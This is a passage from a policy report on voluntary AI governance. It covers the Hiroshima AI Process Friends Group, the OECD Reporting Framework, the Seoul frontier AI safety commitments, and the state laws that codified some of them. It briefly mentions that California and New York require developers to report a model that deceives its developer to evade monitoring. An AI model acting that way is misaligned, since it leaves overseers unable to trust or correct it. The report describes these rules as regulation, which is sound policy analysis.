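Several Friends Group members have also joined a rival body, the China-backed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Serbia was one of 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, alongside Brazil and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Four other Friends Group members, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, also joined, according to Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026). Governments in the Friends Group evidently do not have to choose between the G7's approach and China's, so the group's growth is a poor measure of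 how many governments prefer the G7's.

### The meetings and the Partners Community

Members met only online until 27 and 28 February 2025, when they gathered in Tokyo to present their AI policies to one another, hear from experts and discuss what they wanted from global governance. According to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), from NICT, a Japanese state research institute, senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended. The group had 55 members at the time.

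Japan used this meeting to launch the Partners Community, in which companies and international organisations support the group's work. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists its two tasks as helping member governments understand and apply the Hiroshima texts and persuading more AI companies to fill in the Reporting Framework. The community's 16 founding members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, about seven large Japanese companies, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk. Anthropic, the World Economic Forum and eight others had joined by October 2025, and by March 2026 the community had 38 members.

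The second meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. According to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 34 of the 66 members took part, including Japan. Attendance fell from nearly three-quarters of the members to about half, while the group grew by eleven members. By contrast, 32 of the 38 partner organisations attended. Travelling to Tokyo costs a government more than joining does, so attendance is a slightly better guide to interest than the membership list.

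Countries outside the G7 were more enthusiastic. Japan was the only G7 member among the nine countries that took part at ministerial level. Five of the other eight (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru) are also outside the OECD.

### What members do under the Action Plan

The March meeting ended with a plan for the following year, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) Action Plan, which names the leader of every project. Only four of the 66 members (6%) have a government body among the leaders: Japan, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand. Counting the United Kingdom, which will co-host a workshop that Thailand leads, would raise the share to 8%.

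The plan has seven strands of work:

| Strand | Governments leading | Examples of other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework | Japan, Thailand | OECD |
| Seminars on AI governance and transparency | Japan, Egypt, Singapore | Adobe, Google, SaferAI |
| Information about AI governance on websites | None | Anthropic, Fujitsu, Microsoft |
| Study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other frameworks | Japan, Singapore | Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea |
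| Sharing examples of AI in use | Japan | OpenAI, Salesforce |
| AI Academy courses for member countries | Japan | World Bank |
| Programmes for students and young AI specialists | Japan, through its aid agency | Microsoft, Asian Productivity Organization |

Some of this work is new. Thailand's workshop will test a prototype of the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit and collect comments from Southeast Asia. The toolkit is meant to help emerging and developing economies write AI policy. Singapore plans a workshop on the performance and safety of chatbots and a session on the risks of AI agents. It will also work with Japan to compare the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's guide to AI governance. The comparison could help regulators in the region if they later write rules on the same subjects.

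Other entries mostly describe what an organisation already does. Autodesk, an American software company, reports that it has published more than 40 "AI transparency cards" about its products, and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI cites an existing website on AI security. Egypt is named as a leader of the seminars, but the project annex has no entry for it.

All the work is voluntary, and no project commits a government to change a law or apply the Hiroshima texts to its own agencies. Still, Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, the only governments besides Japan that lead projects, are all outside the OECD. If the group is changing what any government does, the change is probably that officials in these three countries spend time on joint work.

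### How the Reporting Framework works

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor how developers apply the code of conduct. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened the Reporting Framework in February 2025. The OECD sets out the process:

1. An organisation checks that it is eligible. It must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation.
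2. It answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
3. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are correct or the practices any good.
4. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", a logo with a cherry blossom and an olive tree. The listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance.
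5. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it misses the yearly deadline, knowingly gives false information or acts inconsistently with its report. Removal is a mild penalty, and because the OECD does not routinely check the substance of reports, a false answer would usually go unnoticed unless someone else exposed it.

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk identification, security, public documentation and AI-generated content. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest evaluation so far, draws on the published reports, a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. By its count, the OECD had published a first batch of 19 reports by early May 2025 and a total of 24 by late November. CAIDP puts the total at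 25 a year after the first batch, so only about six reports were added in that year.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Companies described their safety testing but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. Some developers of large models gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on links to their own policies, although they face the closest scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports.

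The evaluation was published by the Brookings Institution, which receives general donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had filed reports. These donations make the evaluation's criticism more credible, but they are a reason for some caution about its more favourable finding that preparing a report helped organisations clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. If that finding is right, reporting changes conduct slightly, even when outsiders learn little from the reports.

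### Why most new members' companies could not report

Friends Group membership does not make a country's companies eligible for the Reporting Framework. Bogen and colleagues name 13 member countries that were outside all three eligible categories: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam. They were unsure whether the three EU countries on this list might qualify through the EU's own adherence to the OECD principles.

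Nine countries joined the Friends Group between its launch and October 2025. Seven of them are among the 13 whose governments could support the process but whose companies could not report, which is the main thing it asks of companies. The other two are Egypt, an OECD Adherent, and Israel, an OECD member, whose companies could report. By late November 2025, an Israeli organisation had done so and no Egyptian one had. Israel's eligibility came from the OECD, so that report is not evidence that joining the Friends Group had an effect.

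Of the 24 organisations that had reported by then, 20 were from G7 countries (nine from Japan, seven from the United States, two from Canada and two from Germany). The others were from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Infosys, a large IT company, has since become the first Indian organisation to take part. It was eligible because India is a member of the Global Partnership on AI.

### What version 2.0 changed

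On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a shorter and more structured questionnaire. It has separate routes for companies that build models, companies that build applications on top of them and companies that only deploy AI, so each can focus on the questions that apply to it. It also covers AI agents and connects to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (OECD, 2026). The OECD aims to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones.

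Organisations now answer many of the questions by ticking boxes. For example, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lets an organisation tick that it consults outside experts when it updates its list of risks, or that it follows a named external standard. This addresses one of the main complaints about the first round, because ticked answers are much easier to compare than essays of different lengths. But ticking a box also takes less effort than writing a description, and a company with poor practices can tick the same boxes as one with good ones. The trial rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the policy of not verifying the substance of answers.

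At the launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to report under version 2.0, twice as many as had already published reports. Many are French, such as Mistral AI, Capgemini and the Paris transport operator RATP, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Bogen and colleagues had recommended opening the framework to every Friends Group country, but the OECD did not include this in its summary of the main changes. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, which should show how many organisations kept their pledges.

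### The case for easy entry

Japan argues for a wide group on the grounds that countries need to talk before they can agree on rules. Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, makes this case most fully in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. Takemi argues that questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices, which summit declarations alone rarely do. The best evidence is the Reporting Framework, because the OECD used the first reports and the complaints about them to design version 2.0. However, the organisations that took part were nearly all from G7 countries and would have been eligible without the Friends Group. The comparison with ASEAN's guide is a better example for governments outside the G7, but it is at an early stage.

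Capacity building is easier to demonstrate. Members can attend the AI Academy and the toolkit workshops, which a ministry with few AI specialists may find more useful than another set of principles. But countries can sometimes get such help without joining. In the week of the March 2026 meeting, Japan hosted AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries, according to its foreign ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). Brazil was only an observer at the meeting.

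Japan also has its own interests in a large group. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links cooperation with developing countries to "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". This does not make the training less useful, but it gives Japan reasons to welcome new members whether or not they intend to regulate AI.

The promise to give other countries a voice is the weakest part of the case so far. Australia said the group would help Indo-Pacific countries contribute to the debate, and members now present their policies and speak at meetings. But the G7 had finished the principles and the code five months before the group existed. Takemi notes that the G7 presented both as living documents, so members could still influence a revision. If the G7 changed either text at the request of a country outside the G7, that would be good evidence that these countries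 have a real say.

The opposite view is that a group without duties can keep growing without changing anything. The membership figures fit this view well. Although 17 governments joined in under two years, members' obligations have not changed since the group began, attendance has fallen, and 62 of the 66 members lead no project. Membership is also weak evidence of a government's plans for regulation, because nearly every OECD country belongs, including countries with and without AI statutes.

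CAIDP, which belongs to the Partners Community, shares part of this concern. It welcomed the first company reports but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention.

Japanese officials have at times described the group as a step towards rules. At the 2025 meeting, a state minister spoke of promoting international rule-making through a common understanding of the problems. Japan's plan with ASEAN offers cooperation on AI strategies "or legislative framework", which could help a Friends Group member in Southeast Asia write an AI law. Such a law would be weak evidence that joining the group leads to binding rules, because Japan made the offer to ASEAN countries as such, and the government might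 well have received the same help without joining.

Members could give the process more force without a treaty or a new statute. Bogen and colleagues suggest that Friends Group governments treat a meaningful report as an advantage when they award contracts, funding or partnerships. This would give companies a commercial reason to report and governments a reason to read the reports closely. The Action Plan for 2026 includes no such project.

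## How companies join the Seoul frontier AI commitments, and which promises became law

Companies that join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promise more than a government does when it adheres to the OECD principles or enters the Friends Group. Each company agrees to publish a specific document by a set date, so anyone can check whether it did. California, New York and Illinois have since made this a legal requirement for the largest developers. No American state has made a law of the most demanding promise, which is to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot reduce enough.

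### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

- Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V).
- Companies are accountable for developing and deploying them safely, which includes assigning responsibilities and resources (paragraph VI).
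- Companies are transparent with outsiders, including governments, about how they do this (paragraphs VII and VIII).

Under the first outcome, which contains most of the substance, a company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains which safeguards will keep the risk below them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories had to set this out in a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

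The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such rules "if-then commitments". For example, a company might set a threshold that a model crosses if it gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If a model crossed it in testing, the company would add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If the risk was still above the threshold, the company would have to withhold the model.

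The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Its home government contributes to the thresholds only "as appropriate", and the company can keep sensitive commercial information out of its public reports. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains why. The promise to withhold a model would therefore be hard to break if the company's thresholds are vague, whereas a missing framework is an obvious breach.

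Signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, such as testing by outsiders, protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The list covers the same eight subjects as the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, so research on those commitments is relevant to this part of the Seoul text.

Governments signed two other documents at the summit, the Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement. The law firm Freshfields treats these separately from the company pledge. Both are political commitments between states, and a developer that breaks its own promise does not put any government in breach.

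### How 16 signatories became 20

The first 16 companies to join came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that the British and South Korean governments had "secured" the companies' commitment, which suggests that officials approached them.

Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models: Magic, an American start-up that makes coding models; the chip maker NVIDIA; and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government added new organisations to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, according to the document's update log. The log does not show when they agreed to the commitments.

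The UK page lists no criteria for joining and describes no application process. It had not been updated again by June 2026, so the total number of signatories is probably still 20. Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have never signed. Apple signed the White House commitments but is also missing from the Seoul list.

The two host governments did not set up a body to monitor the signatories or a procedure for removing them. The summits might have filled that gap, but their focus has moved from safety towards investment and adoption. After the Paris summit, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the commitments remained in place for the 20 signatories but that the future of such standards was uncertain.

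### Who published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework for severe risks. The table combines the original list of signatories with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker of the companies that have published frameworks.

| | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
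| Four later signatories | Magic, NVIDIA | MiniMax, 01.AI |

This is 63% of the first group and 50% of the four late joiners. The difference means little, because one more framework would have raised the late joiners' share to 75%.

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise concludes that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, failed to keep the promise.

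The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. A METR review from August 2024 covered three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) could list all twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven appeared in the first three months of that year. Some of these companies would probably have published a framework eventually, but it is hard to explain why so many did so around the Paris summit unless the pledge at least hurried them. The EU was drafting rules on the same subject at the time, so the Seoul pledge may not have been the only cause.

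After March 2025, progress nearly stopped. In December 2025, METR still listed the same six signatories as having no framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. The institute's earlier scoring sheet, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had credited Z.ai with one. This was probably a mistake, because METR listed the company's framework as missing both before and after.

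Some companies published a document by the deadline but did not fulfill the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first 16 signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every component. It gave six of those ten an F. The best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both appear on METR's list of publishers. xAI's document was only a draft.

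### What the frameworks are worth

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from the non-profit SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

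Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, Cohere (8%) scored lowest, and the median was 18%. The two late joiners that published a framework, NVIDIA (16%) and Magic (11%), scored below the median of 19% for the ten original signatories. But two of the original signatories, Naver and Cohere, scored lower than both.

These percentages rate only what the frameworks commit companies to do, so they do not mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets. A developer would score well for a well-written framework even if it ignored it, and badly if its good practices were unpublished. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

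A more realistic benchmark is the 54% that a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. That is three times the median, so most companies could strengthen their frameworks by adopting provisions their competitors already have.

Some of the companies' weakest scores are on points that the Seoul text specifically covers. Paragraph II requires companies to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and a footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

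The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the most recent scoring of the Seoul promises, but it covers only nine companies. A panel of seven experts graded each company's safety framework, among other things.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
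| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

All five companies that published a framework had signed the commitments, and neither of the two non-signatories had published one. But Z.ai and Mistral signed without publishing a framework, and their grades match those of the non-signatories. In these four cases, outsiders could not tell from a signature alone which company took severe risks more seriously.

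Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, since Meta had released open models and still wrote one.

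### The White House commitments as a measure of delivery

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to systematically measuring whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more did so that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The paper breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point if they found enough.

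The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so the scores are better read as a measure of how much outsiders could verify. A company that scored zero may still have taken security measures and had good reasons not to describe them in public. Some signatories also build few models of their own and so have fewer weights to protect.

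Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were all in the first group, and each scored at least 60%. All six are also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and most are very large. The governments probably approached the most important developers first, and those had more safety staff and more to publish. Because of this selection effect, the pattern does not show that signing early made a company behave better.

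Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much the commitments had changed companies' behavior, because they had no comparable scores from before 2023 or for companies that did not sign. They recommend that future signatories report what they did for each promise, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway. The Seoul text improves on the White House one here by requiring every company to publish a framework.

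### How frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have revised their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework from September 2023 to May 2025, and another five in 2026. Some revisions added detail. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Meta explained more about how it identifies threats and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

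Companies have weakened their promises to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards. The institute's reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own.

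These changes are hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which makes no exception for competitors. A company that deployed a model above its threshold because a rival had already done so would break its commitment. It is less clear whether reserving the right to do so would also break it, because the Seoul text lets approaches "evolve" if the company publicly explains why. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which the text does not allow. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the company left out of the final version in August 2025.

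A company that weakens its safety framework may still act cautiously. In April 2026, two months after it loosened its pause commitment, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as consistent with the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models. It adds that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another developer might have chosen differently.

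### Which promises became law

Three sets of rules now cover much the same ground as the Seoul text. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act has been amended to bring it closer to California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

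Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A code of practice explains how to do this in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

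The table compares the Seoul promises with the final versions of these rules. It draws mainly on a CSIS comparison of nine frontier AI texts up to June 2026.

| | Seoul commitments | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 20 companies that agreed | Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU designates |
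| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it | Publish it | Supply it to the EU's AI Office |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding a model that is too risky | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | Not required | In the bill that first passed, but not in the final text | Under the code, a company proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable |
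| Reporting serious incidents | No deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Consider results "as appropriate" | Disclose whether the company used it | Disclose whether the company used it | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | In an earlier version only | Yes, through a separate EU directive |
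| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The promise to publish a framework became law almost unchanged in California and New York. California's SB 53 also lets the state fine a company for violating its own framework, whereas under the Seoul text a company that ignored its own thresholds would face only criticism. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

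Because California enforces what a company wrote in its framework, the company can lower its legal risk by writing less or by replacing "will" with "may". The law could therefore make frameworks more reliable but less ambitious. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so the main pressure may come from publicity and the possibility of fines for repeated violations.

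Some of the new duties go beyond the Seoul commitments. All three sets of rules require companies to report incidents by a deadline, which the Seoul signatories never promised to do. In California and New York, a developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage.

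Much less of the promise to withhold a dangerous model became law. As first passed, the RAISE Act would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but New York removed this ban from the final text. The EU code keeps a version of the promise, though the developer again judges whether the risks are acceptable.

The state laws cover fewer companies than signed the Seoul commitments. Using public estimates of training runs, CSIS calculated that only OpenAI and xAI had models above the 10²⁶ threshold in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers do not always disclose how much computation they use. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025 that refers to California's law. A start-up such as Magic almost certainly falls below the revenue limit, so its Seoul promise remains voluntary in those states.

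The EU's lower threshold covers more developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, declined to sign the code. By signing the code, Mistral committed to give the AI Office the kind of framework that it has not published.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than the other two by requiring developers to submit to independent evaluation, a requirement that California and New York had considered and dropped.

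### Federal attempts to override the state laws

These state laws may not last, because the Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single national rule. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws.

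States continued to legislate on AI six months after the president's warning, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the suspension would apply to laws that target the development of AI models. Roll Call also reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

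The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If Congress passed it, California and New York could lose the power to enforce their laws, but the central Seoul promise would become binding nationwide. If a federal statute only blocked state laws, the promise would remain voluntary for American developers, apart from their obligations in the EU.

Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The firm adds that all three states prepared for one with laws that let developers meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard.

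### Did the Seoul commitments help to produce these laws?

Some supporters expected the promises to become law. When the companies signed, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the pledge "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, called it an important step but said that regulation would have to accompany it. SB 53, which followed 16 months later, fits these expectations because it required large developers to do what the signatories had promised.

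However, safety frameworks are older than the summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted one later that year. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to have a safety protocol, so he cannot have got the idea from the companies' signatures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September, and Wiener went on to write SB 53.

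The official record suggests that SB 53 had a different immediate source, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It was published by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and was much narrower than SB 1047. CSIS found that New York then moved towards California's text, so the report probably influenced the final RAISE Act indirectly.

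CSIS attributes the similarities between these texts to "coevolution". Largely the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several of them at once between 2023 and 2025, so ideas spread among the texts in every direction. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the California report and the study that scored companies on their White House promises. People like him could easily have passed evidence about voluntary commitments to those who drafted the laws, although this does not mean that the evidence changed what they wrote.

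In 2025 Anthropic also proposed a transparency framework for the largest developers, explicitly as a model for legislation. That proposal and the company's own practice are at least as plausible a source for the new laws as its Seoul promise.

The commitments most likely helped by making frameworks more common. A duty is much harder to call impractical when twelve companies already fulfil it, including smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic. Without the commitments, California would probably still have required frameworks, but legislators would have had fewer examples and the industry might have resisted more. This modestly supports the claim that soft adherence leads to binding commitments. The claim applies to the industry as a whole, because the state laws cover developers based on their size, not on whether they signed.

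### Do companies sign in order to delay laws?

Sceptics suspect that companies make voluntary promises so that governments will see less need for statutes. The lobbying record gives this view some support. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after pressure from the technology industry. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

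If the commitments were meant to delay regulation, though, they did not delay it much. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after the summit. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, but he signed SB 53 a year later. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, although the EU later postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The laws might have come sooner without the pledge, but the evidence from these jurisdictions does not suggest it. The White House commitments were explicitly temporary, since companies said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

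Industry had more success shaping the content of the laws than their timing. CSIS observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. It thinks legislators probably dropped the duty to withhold dangerous models because of industry opposition and a concern that it was too prescriptive. Sixteen companies had already promised in Seoul to withhold such models, but that promise was not legally enforceable.

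## When joining is a cheap signal

Outsiders may still learn something about whoever makes a promise that no court can enforce, if someone who did not mean it could not easily have made the same promise. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in the context of job applicants and military crises, and much of what they found also applies to governments and AI companies.

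### Signals that only some can afford

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants can use education to signal their productivity, but this helps the employer tell them apart only if the more productive ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise "everyone will invest in the signal in exactly the same way".

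In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. *y* units of education cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

- The less productive workers stay out of education if 2 − *y\** < 1, so *y\** has to be above 1.
- The more productive workers get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** has to be below 2.

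Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. Below 1 both groups would meet it, and above 2 neither would.

Spence assumed that people look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Governments and large AI companies often make public promises, so reputation could partly replace the signaling costs that keep signals honest in his model.

### What an observer learns from joining

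Suppose 100 states are deciding whether to join a voluntary AI text. Forty are sincere, meaning they would later accept binding rules, and sixty are not. An observer knows these numbers but cannot tell which states are sincere. Joining gives every state a benefit worth 10, for example through training, good publicity and access to meetings. A state joins if this benefit is greater than the burden of joining.

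| Cost to a sincere state | Cost to an insincere state | Who joins | Chance that a joiner is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All 100 states | 40% |
| 4 | 14 | The 40 sincere states | 100% |
| 4 | Varies, but below 10 for 30% of them | The 40 sincere states and 18 others | About 69% |

The last figure comes from Bayes' rule:

P(sincere, given that the state joined) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.18) ≈ 0.69.

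An observer can tell sincere states from insincere ones by whether they join only if the benefit of joining lies between the cost to sincere states and the higher cost to insincere ones. If those costs are 1 and 2, for example, and the benefit is above 2, both kinds of state join and the observer learns nothing, even though joining costs insincere states twice as much.

A generous sponsor can therefore make joining less informative. If the benefit rose from 10 to 15 while the costs stayed at 4 and 14, all 100 states would join, and the observer's estimate would return to 40%. Japan's AI courses for Friends Group members may well be useful, but they also give governments a reason to join that is unrelated to regulation.

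In the example, every state that stays out is insincere, which is too simple. Real governments also stay out because they have few staff or prefer another forum.

### When cheap talk still informs

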